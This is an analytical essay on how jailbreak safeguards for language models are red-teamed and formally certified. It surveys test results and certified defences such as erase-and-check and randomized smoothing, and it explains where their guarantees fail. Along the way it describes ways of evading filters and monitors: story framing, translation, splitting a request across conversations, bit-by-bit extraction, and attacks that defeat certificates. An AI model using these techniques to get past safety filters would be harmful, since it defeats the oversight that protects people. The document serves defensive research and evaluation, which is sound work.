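A standard would have to specify whether a break means obtaining single harmful answers or reliably completing a long attack. Against the same testers and the same attack, Fable 5's safeguards lasted a few hours by the first definition and had survived the whole test so far by the second.

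Other teams tested the same safeguards, or close copies of them on an older model. Anthropic lists their results in the system card:

| Testers | Effort | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours with established techniques | Nothing |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over some 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
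| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an attack it had built on an earlier version | An exploit for one flaw in Firefox |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then parts of longer attacks |

The unnamed partner's test is the closest to a literal reading of "known attacks", and by that test the safeguards were perfect. AISI got further in a few hours than the bounty hunters did in a thousand, though the two groups had different goals and the hunters worked under restrictions, such as not being able to automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Readers can learn little from a test's total hours unless they know who spent them and what access those testers had.

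Trajectory Labs also spent about five days trying AISI's February technique. The team got some single answers and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. So an attack that had worked on the best-defended systems in February fell short against new safeguards within four months, at least when this team used it.

### What a pass has to state

Nasr and colleagues write that a test can, at best, fail to show that a defence is broken. A pass then means only that the testers found no successful attack, so a reader needs to know how hard they searched.

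The budget should cover working hours, the testers' experience, computing power, and the number of queries. It should also state what the testers knew about the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) is unusually concrete, reporting over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about a month of continuous work for a thousand GPUs. Nasr and colleagues consider a far smaller search, 24 hours on a cluster, too low a bar.

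OpenAI used CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities, to measure the best jailbreak it had found. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak, so the attack did not make the model less capable. With the safeguards on, it succeeded on 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model succeeded on none of the tasks with the same jailbreak. OpenAI still considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model.

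The 0% is a good result, but it comes from a known attack that the developer had just fixed. The best result from a fresh search of similar size against the new safeguards would be more useful. The same applies to a fix Anthropic made in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks that technique over 99% of the time but raises more false alarms on ordinary coding. It adds that US government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The 99% alone does not measure how the safeguards perform against an attacker who knows about the new filter and tries to work around it.

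A retest should therefore rerun old attacks, to catch fixes that no longer work, and search for new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then attacked the model with its latest automated methods.

A pass also needs a date and an expiry date. Nobody can calculate the right interval, but Anthropic's result of January 2026 was only weeks old when AISI announced its new technique. Some events should trigger a retest sooner:

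- **The developer changes the model or its safeguards.** Fable 5.1, for example, permits some searching for software vulnerabilities that Anthropic had blocked in Fable 5, so results for the older model don't simply carry over. A gain in capability is no substitute for a retest, since it accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness when AISI analysed data from a public contest.
- **Someone confirms a jailbreak.** The retest should use the version that the public will get, which is the check AISI was unable to complete for GPT-5.5.
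- **Someone develops a new class of attack.** Testers should try it on models that have already passed, even if nobody has reported a problem with them.

In a complete result, the evaluators might state that in March 2027 four specialists spent six weeks looking for one technique that completed more than half of a listed set of cyber tasks, and failed to find one, with the full design of the safeguards, unlimited queries and 50,000 GPU-hours. The result would expire in September, or earlier if one of the events above occurred. This is clumsier than "robust against the strongest known attack", but another team could repeat the test and a court could tell whether the developer had met the requirement.

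The harm from a jailbreak also depends on when it happens. Anthropic and several partners have drafted a severity scale that compares what a jailbreak provides with what attackers could already get elsewhere. In one of their examples, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A safeguard can therefore become less important over time even as it becomes easier to break.

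### Whether a dated pass is worth having

One could object that all this makes a pass worthless. AISI broke every system it had tested up to late 2025, and the developers themselves expect more jailbreaks. If anyone with a new attack can refute a certificate tomorrow, it seems closer to a report on current conditions than a guarantee.

The objection is right about certificates that promise the absence of jailbreaks, since testing cannot establish that. But a dated pass means only that a particular effort failed to break the model. This still separates the model that was jailbroken in 10 minutes from the one that took 7 hours. The difference matters in practice because many would-be attackers lack either the skill or the patience. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack.

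Delaying attackers has some value even if they eventually succeed. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous capability exists but malicious users cannot yet get it cheaply. Software companies can use that time to fix vulnerabilities, for example. Developers can also detect an attack during the hours or days it takes. Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

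The value of the delay depends on whether the developer repairs the safeguards after the first successful attack. Without a repair, anyone who has a shared jailbreak can skip the seven hours. A standard that accepts dated passes should therefore also require the developer to monitor for jailbreaks and fix them within a set time.

Developers of open-weight models cannot meet that requirement for copies people have already downloaded, and they cannot withdraw those copies when the pass expires. Anyone who has a copy can switch off the filters or cheaply train away the refusals. The objection is much stronger for these models because a test before release would have to anticipate every attack people develop while the copies remain useful, which a search with a fixed budget cannot do.

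## How a certified bound for a language model is proved

A certificate covers known and future attacks, but only within its *perturbation set*, a stated set of changes to the input such as "any 20 tokens added to the end". The *certified radius* is the largest number of changes for which the proof holds.

Nobody can try all 10<sup>94</sup> endings of that length, so researchers start with a classifier, usually a safety filter, that labels messages "harmful" or "safe". They wrap it in a procedure that limits how much a small change to the message can affect the label.

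### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check. It runs a filter on the whole incoming message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to a maximum of $m$ tokens removed. If the filter flags any of these texts, the service blocks the message.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$ when it sees it alone. The proof that an added ending cannot help takes three lines:

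1. The attacker sends $P$ followed by $s$ extra tokens, where $s \le m$.
2. One of the shortened texts has exactly $s$ tokens removed, so it is $P$.
3. The filter flags $P$, so the service blocks the message.

The proof doesn't depend on which tokens the attacker adds, so 21 checks cover all 10<sup>94</sup> endings of 20 tokens. It also requires no knowledge of how the filter works. The method can be this simple because its guarantee covers only attempts to make harmful requests look safe. Attackers gain little by making a harmless request look harmful.

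The certified share is then at least the share of plain harmful requests that the filter catches, which testers can measure without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, a general-purpose model that they instructed to act as a filter, caught 92%. They also trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, using 400 of the requests, and it caught all of the other 120. (By the rule of three, a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5% on similar ones.)

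When the DistilBERT filter ran without erase-and-check, an automated attack that added 12 tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check, the same filter provably catches all 120 requests, whatever the attacker adds within the limit. A faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened texts still caught over 90% of attacks in tests, but it has no certificate because it might skip the text that equals $P$.

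The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. The procedure has to try deleting every possible block to cover one block inserted anywhere, and every possible subset of tokens to cover scattered additions. The table gives the number of checks for a 100-token message in which the attacker may have added up to 20 of the tokens. It also gives the longest additions that Kumar and colleagues tested using DistilBERT.

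| Where the attacker adds tokens | Checks needed | Longest addition tested | Safe prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | 21 | 30 tokens | over 98% |
| One block anywhere | 1,811 | 30 tokens | 98.3% |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 6 tokens | 99.2% |

Covering a 30-token block took 0.3 seconds per prompt on one GPU, which is fast enough for a service to use, but covering just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, which would hardly be practical.

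Extra checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Removing the last word from "How do I blow up a balloon?" leaves a question that a filter might well flag. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 19% of safe messages. The actual rates were lower, about 2% for DistilBERT and 3% for Llama 2, partly because verdicts on overlapping texts tend to agree. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and it became so much slower and less accurate with inserted blocks that the researchers stopped at blocks of 12 tokens.

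### Randomized smoothing

If the attacker replaces words in the request instead of adding words, deleting words cannot restore the original. *Randomized smoothing* can cover replacements. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019, for images. Their procedure adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. A small change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot shift many votes.

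Text has no close equivalent of slightly changing a pixel's brightness, so researchers usually hide random tokens instead. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) is an early application of this method to language models.

Suppose a message has $d$ tokens and each copy shows the classifier a random $k$ of them. Let $p$ be the share of all possible copies that the classifier calls harmful. An attacker now replaces $r$ tokens. To find out how far $p$ can fall, compare the original with the attacked message, using the same random positions for both:

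1. If the $k$ visible positions include none of the changed tokens, the two copies are identical and so get the same verdict. This happens with probability
$$\rho = \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}},$$
which is the number of ways to choose $k$ tokens from the unchanged ones, divided by the number of ways to choose $k$ from all of them.
2. The other copies, a share of $1-\rho$, contain at least one changed token. In the worst case, the attack turns every "harmful" verdict among them into "safe".
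3. The share of "harmful" verdicts after the attack is therefore at least $p-(1-\rho)$.

The majority verdict is certain to remain "harmful" if

$$p-(1-\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose a message has 100 tokens, 10 of them are visible in each copy, and the verdict is "harmful" on at least 95% of copies. If the attacker changes five tokens, 41.6% of copies contain at least one of them, so at least 95% − 41.6% = 53.4% of the verdicts are still "harmful". With six changes the bound falls to 47.2%, which is no longer a majority, so the certified radius is five tokens.

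A better classifier would hardly help. Even one that called every copy harmful would reach a radius of only six, because at least one of seven changed tokens would be visible in more than half of the copies. Hiding more of the text would increase the radius further. With only 5 of the 100 tokens visible, the radius would be 11, but the classifier would have to recognize a harmful request from five scattered tokens 95% of the time. With 50 visible, the radius would be zero, because a single changed token would appear in half of the copies.

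Images are easier to certify than text because a noisy picture could usually have come from either the original or the altered version, so even a 60% majority can give a useful radius. A text copy that shows a changed word can only have come from the attacked message, so the proof has to treat every such copy as misclassified.

### Sampling

There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ways to choose 10 tokens from 100, so nobody calculates $p$ exactly. Evaluators instead classify a random sample of copies and calculate a value that $p$ probably exceeds. If all $N$ sampled copies get the verdict "harmful", the evaluators can be 99% confident that $p$ is at least $0.01^{1/N}$. For $N = 100$ this minimum is 95.5%, just enough for the radius of five in the example.

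The certificate then comes with a confidence level. At 99% confidence per request, evaluators who certify 1,000 requests should expect up to ten estimates of $p$ to be too high. Some of these may lead to a false certificate, although many will leave the radius unchanged. For 99% confidence in the whole set, a standard has to require much higher confidence for each request.

The filter also has to sample when it is in use. Suppose an attacker changes five tokens and does as much damage as the bound allows, so that 53.4% of all copies still look harmful. A vote among 100 random copies would then fail to reach a majority about 28% of the time, and the attacker could simply try again. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a formula for how many copies a reliable vote requires. By that formula, reducing the failure rate to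 one in a million would take about 6,000 copies of every message, including all the harmless ones. (The guarantee in their title assumes that enough copies lead to a refusal in the first place, and the earlier defence *SmoothLLM* (2023) also relies on an assumption about how models react to altered text.)

### A radius of two tokens

Chen and colleagues report an average radius of 2.02 tokens for their GPT-4o detector on 50 short AdvBench requests. To certify each request, they used a million copies, each with about 10% of its tokens replaced at random. Another model tried to repair each copy before the detector read it.

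With so little noise, a majority vote would certify nothing. In the version that hides 10% of tokens instead of replacing them, a copy hides a given changed token 10% of the time and both of two changed tokens 1% of the time. So even if the detector called every copy of the original harmful, the proof could guarantee "harmful" votes from only 10% of copies after one change and 1% after two.

Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold far below a majority. Their system flags a message if more than 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000, look harmful. When they recalculated the results for three detectors at a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average radius was zero.

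A low threshold increases the radius of any certificate of this kind. In the example with 100 tokens, it would raise the radius from 5 to 24 without any change to the classifier. Erase-and-check uses an even lower threshold, since it blocks a message after a single "harmful" verdict.

The drawback could be more false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold after classifying 100,000 copies of each of a set of harmless questions and finding no false alarms. But they used the same questions to set and check the threshold, and they say the result does not establish a false-alarm rate for ordinary messages. They also instructed the detector to treat unclear requests as safe, which reduces false alarms but could let more harmful requests through.

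The amount of computation is a more certain problem. The full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 GPUs, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours, with 50 requests for each combination of detector and noise. To be as sure about each incoming message as Chen and colleagues were about their harmless questions, a service would need 100,000 copies of that message.

Fewer copies may be enough for the certificates themselves. Cutting the number of copies from a million to 100,000 did not change the three detectors' average radius, and cutting it to 10,000 lowered the radius only from about 1.6 to 1.4. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, 2025) similarly conclude that researchers can use a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number with little loss. They also extend smoothing from filters to a model's own responses by having a judge with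 a known maximum error rate label each response harmful or harmless.

The radius can't be much larger than two for short requests. If someone replaces "bomb" with "shed" in a request for building instructions, the request is no longer harmful, and a good detector should stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens in each request whose removal would eliminate the harmful meaning. By their count, a detector that was always right could reach an average radius of at most 2.12, so a radius of 2.02 is close to the limit.

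Another of their configurations, which used GPT-4o to repair the altered text, exceeded this limit with a radius of 2.76. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have reconstructed harmful requests whose key words were gone. If so, the extra radius is a defect, because the filter would flag messages that are no longer harmful.

### A radius of six tokens after a fixed opening

The average radius of 6.41 tokens for the Llama-3-8B detector comes from a different setting. Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed, added 20 units of padding to the end, and then randomly replaced about a quarter of the tokens after the first ten. The radius counts replacements anywhere after those ten tokens, so it doesn't mean that the detector withstands any added ending of six tokens.

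The radius also rises with the amount of noise. It was 11.47 when half of the tokens were replaced and infinite when all of them were, because the detector then received only the fixed opening, and nothing the attacker wrote afterwards could change its output. This infinite radius has little practical value. If a standard required only a large radius, a developer could meet it with a filter that ignores most of the message.

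### A reported radius of fourteen

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report far larger radii. They trained Llama-3-8B to judge requests with missing tokens, then hid a random subset of the tokens in the user's message while leaving the system's instructions intact. They report that, with 70% of the user's tokens visible, the average radius was 14.6 and the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Certification used 100,000 copies of each request and about 450 GPU-hours in total.

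The reported radii don't follow from the proof. The proof leads to the same condition as the worked example, $p-(1-\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}$. But the theorem and the certification algorithm use a weaker one, which for two possible verdicts amounts to

$$p-(1-\rho) > 0.$$

This guarantees that some copies will still get the original verdict, but the defence needs a majority of them to get it. Suppose a classifier calls every copy harmful unless it contains one particular word. If the attacker replaces another word with that one, 70% of copies will contain it, and the vote will be 70 to 30 for "safe". The published condition would still certify the message against that change.

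The table compares the published radii with the largest radii that the correct condition allows, even for a perfect classifier. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Share of tokens visible | Reported median radius | Most the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
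| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend the 70% setting as the best balance between safety and usefulness, but the proof certifies nothing at that setting. At 10%, it could certify up to six tokens, but the model would score only about nine points above random guessing on the exam.

This mistake doesn't affect the low attack success rate, because that result is empirical. Basic figures also differ between the text and the tables. For the 70% setting, certified accuracy is 94.1% in the text and 89.4% in the table.

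A regulator who accepted the figure of 14.6 without checking it would have approved a guarantee that doesn't exist. A reviewer can find the error by carefully comparing the theorem with its proof, without running attacks or using any computing power. A standard that accepts certificates should require an independent reviewer to make this comparison.

### Attempts to get more from smoothing

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the classifier's outputs more consistent. A language model first picks out the most informative words in the message. The procedure then randomly replaces some of these with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and counts only the votes in the largest group. The paper reports larger radii and less computation than earlier certified methods.

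For two possible verdicts, their condition is

$$p-\gamma(1-\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well the substitutions preserve the verdict. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the condition from the worked example. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the radius in that example would rise from 5 to 19, so the certificate depends heavily on the justification for $\gamma$. If the value holds for every permitted attack, the result is a proof. If it is an estimate from ordinary examples, an attacker may find a change for which it is wrong.

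The radius also counts changes to the selected words, not to the original message. An attacker who changes one word of the message might alter which words the language model selects, and so change several of the selected words at once.

A certificate that only counts changed tokens gives swapping "bomb" for "bombs" the same weight as swapping it for "shed". *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also accounts for the distance between the old and new tokens in the model's *embedding space*, where each token is a list of numbers and similar tokens tend to be close together. Its method, *discrete-continuous smoothing*, gives the model random subsets of tokens and adds noise to their embeddings. To cover text added to the end of a message, it pads the message to a fixed length with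 dummy tokens and treats the attack as replacing them.

Adding noise to embeddings can give a finer guarantee than one stated as a count of tokens, but it normally requires access to the model itself. Deleting words is easier to apply because anyone can do it before sending a message to a commercial model.

### Why nobody verifies the whole network

Erase-and-check and the token-based forms of smoothing use only the classifier's verdicts, so Chen and colleagues could certify a detector built on GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released. Relying only on verdicts also limits the radius that can be certified. They prove that if only $p$ is known about the classifier, no method can guarantee a better bound than theirs, because some possible classifier would do exactly as badly as the bound allows. One example is a classifier that changes its verdict whenever the input contains an altered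 token. GPT-4o is probably much better than that, but knowing $p$ alone is not enough to prove it.

*Exact verification* would turn the network's internal calculations into a system of mathematical constraints and determine whether any permitted input leads to a wrong output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each unit is either active or inactive, so $u$ units whose state is uncertain can produce up to $2^u$ cases. Good software can skip most of them, but Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Llama-3-8B is far larger, with eight billion parameters, and it repeats its calculations for every token it reads.

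Faster methods give up exactness. *Interval bound propagation* calculates a lower and upper limit for each number in one layer of the network, then uses these to calculate limits for the next layer. The limits are valid but often too wide, because the calculation ignores that many of the numbers rise and fall together. The excess tends to grow with each layer, so the output range of a deep network may include both "harmful" and "safe", and the calculation then proves nothing.

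Chen and colleagues consider both approaches difficult to scale to large models. Wang and colleagues, whose final version appeared in March 2026, give the same reason for using smoothing and add that outsiders often cannot see a model's internals. The ICML method and Cheng and colleagues' method, both from 2026, also use smoothing instead of verifying the network.

There may be useful methods between these extremes. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the classifier's verdicts around several related messages instead of one, or proving a limit on how quickly its output can change. Either would rule out some of the worst classifiers that the current bound has to allow for, which could increase the radius. Either would also make the bound harder to calculate, and they leave finding an efficient method to future work.

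## What a certificate leaves unproved

### Attacks outside the perturbation set

An attacker might put a 15-token request into a 200-token story in which one character explains the forbidden procedure to another. That changes far more than the two tokens that Chen and colleagues could certify. Translating the request into another language changes almost every token. Both attacks are outside the certificate's perturbation set, so neither shows that the certificate is wrong.

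Erase-and-check has the same limit. Its proof requires one of the shortened texts to be the plain harmful request, and cutting words off the end of a story doesn't produce that request.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences, including SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, against 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources. The prompts read like ordinary messages, and deleting a short passage doesn't stop them from working. The attack success rate was the same however many tokens erase-and-check removed. A filter for improbable text flagged nothing in 3,000 trials. In another of their case studies, scrambling some of the characters made the attacks succeed more often than with no defence. Nobody had adapted these prompts to the defences, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

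Attackers can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. Pratap and colleagues tried a monitor that gives each message a score $\ell_i$, which is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation. The monitor keeps a running total,

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1}+\ell_i),$$

and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. A theorem shows that, roughly speaking, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay. But the theorem assumes that the scores average above zero once an attack begins. When the attack consisted of innocent-looking pieces, they often didn't, and the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. (Pratap and colleagues chose this scoring rule themselves, because the monitor's designers hadn't specified one, so other versions might do better.)

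A perturbation set can also leave out input channels. Cheng and colleagues keep the system's instructions and the chat template fixed and let the attacker change only the user's query. Their guarantee would not cover instructions hidden in a web page unless the system treated the page as part of the query.

One could try to extend smoothing from changed tokens to changed wording by replacing random noise with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, and then taking a vote. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) found that this defense did well against three attacks on three models, but the defense has no certificate. The proof for hidden tokens works because one can calculate how many noisy copies an original message and an altered one share. Nobody knows how to calculate that for paraphrases and every possible rewording.

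### Stable verdicts can be wrong

A robustness certificate shows that a verdict will not change, but it doesn't show that the verdict is correct. For example, a filter that labels every message "safe" has an infinite certified radius, even though it misses every harmful message.

Attackers can exploit this difference. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered photographs in ways that were large in total but smooth and hard to notice. They chose the changes so that nearly all noisy copies of each picture got the same wrong label. One smoothed classifier labeled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate with a large radius.

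On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the altered pictures had a larger average radius than the originals at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47. On the larger ImageNet set, this happened at only one of three levels, though the ImageNet search tried just 10 of the 999 wrong labels. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that each certificate is "still technically correct", since every picture within the radius gets the same label. But a service that treated a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy input would often have rated the attacks above the ordinary pictures.

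A picture of a swan has a correct label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so proofs about language models need a substitute. *SmoothLLM* assumes a function that determines whether an answer is objectionable. In the experiments, models often replied to heavily scrambled messages by saying that the question made no sense. Some automated judges count this reply as a jailbreak, so heavier scrambling sometimes raised the measured attack success rate.

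In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) start from the set of all harmful responses but acknowledge that nobody can list them all. They therefore use a judge, which could be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any bound they prove applies only to what the judge flags. Judges miss some harmful answers, as FAR.AI's did, and an attacker could search for those.

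### Assumptions about how attacks behave

Some guarantees also depend on an assumption about the attacks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a message, changes some characters at random in each, and has the model answer every copy. If at least half of the answers are harmless, the user gets one of those. Its designers had noticed that the gibberish endings produced by automated attacks are fragile. Their guarantee depends on what they call a "simplifying" assumption that an attack works until at least $k$ characters of the ending have changed and then always fails.

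Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With $N$ copies, the defence succeeds with probability

$$1-\sum_{j<N/2}\binom{N}{j}\,\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j},$$

where the sum is the chance that most of the copies jailbreak the model.

Under the assumption, $\alpha$ is the chance that the random changes alter at least $k$ characters of the ending, which anyone can calculate.

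Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with seven billion parameters and found that success declines gradually. For one combination of model and attack, their fitted curve was

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

It starts at about 30%, drops to 4% after six changes, and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that after at least $k$ changes the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

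$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\times\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ changes in the ending}).$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a message has 240 characters, the attacker's ending makes up 100 of them, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. The chance that at least six of the changes land in the ending is 97.8%, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\alpha$ is at least 92.9%. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of success, but the formula gives more than 99.99% for ten copies.

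That figure is hard to believe because the 5% is an average over many attacks, and, as with repeated attempts, the average hides differences between them. If one attack in twenty always survives the scrambling, it wins every vote, and 5% of attacks succeed however many copies the defence makes. The fitted curve can't rule this out, because its floor of 1.3% might come from attacks that survive any amount of scrambling or from false alarms by the judge.

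The revised guarantee is more realistic but partly empirical. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from attacks they have run, and they say users must repeat the measurement for each model and type of attack. They also assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. When they tried an attack in which another language model rewrites the request to make it more persuasive, the success rate declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The reason for wanting a proof was to cover attacks that nobody has tried, and such an attack could have a much larger $\varepsilon$.

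### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers only approximately, but proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can invalidate a certificate. They dimmed images until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the label. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the label and adjusted it in random steps of less than a millionth of the brightness range. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a permitted change that altered the label, although the verifier had certified that none existed. They succeeded with all five software implementations they tried. Because they chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, failures on ordinary images would probably be much rarer.

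In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked certificates for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They broke as many as 15% of the certificates when they measured the size of each change with ordinary, rounded arithmetic. When they required the true size to lie within the certified radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't a reliable fix, because the size of the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Some attacks still worked after Jin and colleagues subtracted 0.1.

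Floating-point errors can also invalidate the certificates from randomized smoothing. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed an example in which an attack succeeded at a distance of 0.8 despite a certified radius of 1.26. This is the easiest gap to close, because their corrected version of smoothing runs at almost the same speed and gives very similar certificates on the classifiers they tested.

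Certificates that count changed tokens avoid some of these errors, since whole numbers need no rounding, but their implementations can fail in other ways. Erase-and-check assumes that deleting the attacker's tokens leaves exactly the original request. But attackers send text, and the software that divides it into tokens may join the last letters of the request and the first letters of the attacker's addition into one token. Deleting that token also removes the end of the request's last word. The filter would probably still flag the request, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof also assumes that the filter gives the same verdict in use as in testing, but Jia and Rinard found that the same network produces slightly different outputs on different hardware and software.

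### Statistical certificates

The certificates discussed so far are *worst-case*: they cover every input in the perturbation set. A *statistical* certificate limits the chance of failure on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, so it can be correct even if some of those inputs jailbreak the model. Smoothing also relies on random samples, but its sampling creates a small chance that the certificate itself is wrong.

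Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to conversations about 68 harmful goals in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*. For each goal, they collected 100 milder questions on related subjects and defined several methods of combining these into random conversations. They drew 50 conversations for each combination of goal and method, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic answer. The table shows the median intervals for the 40 goals involving cybercrime.

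| Model | Random questions with known jailbreaks | Related questions ending near the goal | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% | 20–47% |

The 72% for DeepSeek-R1 is a lower bound on risk, so it certifies that the model is unsafe. A claim of safety would need a low upper bound, and 50 conversations are too few to give one. Even a model that gave no catastrophic answers in 50 conversations would have an upper bound of 7.1%. To certify a risk below 0.1% by the same method, testers would need about 3,700 conversations without a catastrophic answer.

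The bounds also depend heavily on the distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lower bound rises from 3% to 20% when the conversations lead towards the goal instead of combining random questions with jailbreaks. For DeepSeek-R1, the bound is higher with the random questions. A real attacker can try both, or use a method that isn't in the table.

Wang and colleagues still have a good reason to use probabilities. There are so many possible conversations that they expect a catastrophic one to exist for any model, so a guarantee that none exists would be false for every model and would not help anyone compare them. *BEAVER* (2025) uses a similar approach with 300 prompts per task. It certifies, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test are risky for each of five models.

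It is easier to prove that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues study a single fixed prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The possible responses form a tree, and the probability of each branch is the product of its token probabilities. Adding up the harmful branches that a search has found gives an exact lower bound on the chance of harm, with no confidence level needed. A useful upper bound would require accounting for nearly all of the remaining probability. (Their proof also assumes that a response that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. A list of banned words meets this condition, but a classifier might flag half an answer and then pass the whole.)

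*C-SafeGen* (2026) provides an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the risk from a model and its guardrails. The bound can be informative about ordinary use, where future requests resemble the sample used to calculate it, but it may not hold under attack, because attackers can choose requests unlike those in the sample.

### Arguments that filtering is impossible

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no amount of work on filters could close all these gaps. They start from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Because language models can write programs, no filter can correctly sort all of their output into malicious and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory. The theorem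 also rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter that blocked every program it could not verify would be safe, although it would block many harmless ones.

Their next argument, about coded text, assumes that a model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that a harmful text in code still counts as harmful if the reader can decode it. For any innocent-looking text, some code would turn a harmful text into it. A filter that checks only the output therefore has to allow everything or nothing. But this proof treats a text as harmful if it *could* be a coded message, even if the model used no code, so a cake recipe would count as harmful. The result also doesn't cover filters that check the prompt as well as the output, or that examine the model's internal workings.

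Glukhov and colleagues also describe attackers who request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into a prohibited text. Even a filter that allows only two different answers lets a user extract such a text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, and a provider that monitors accounts could notice this. They recommend conventional security measures such as access control.

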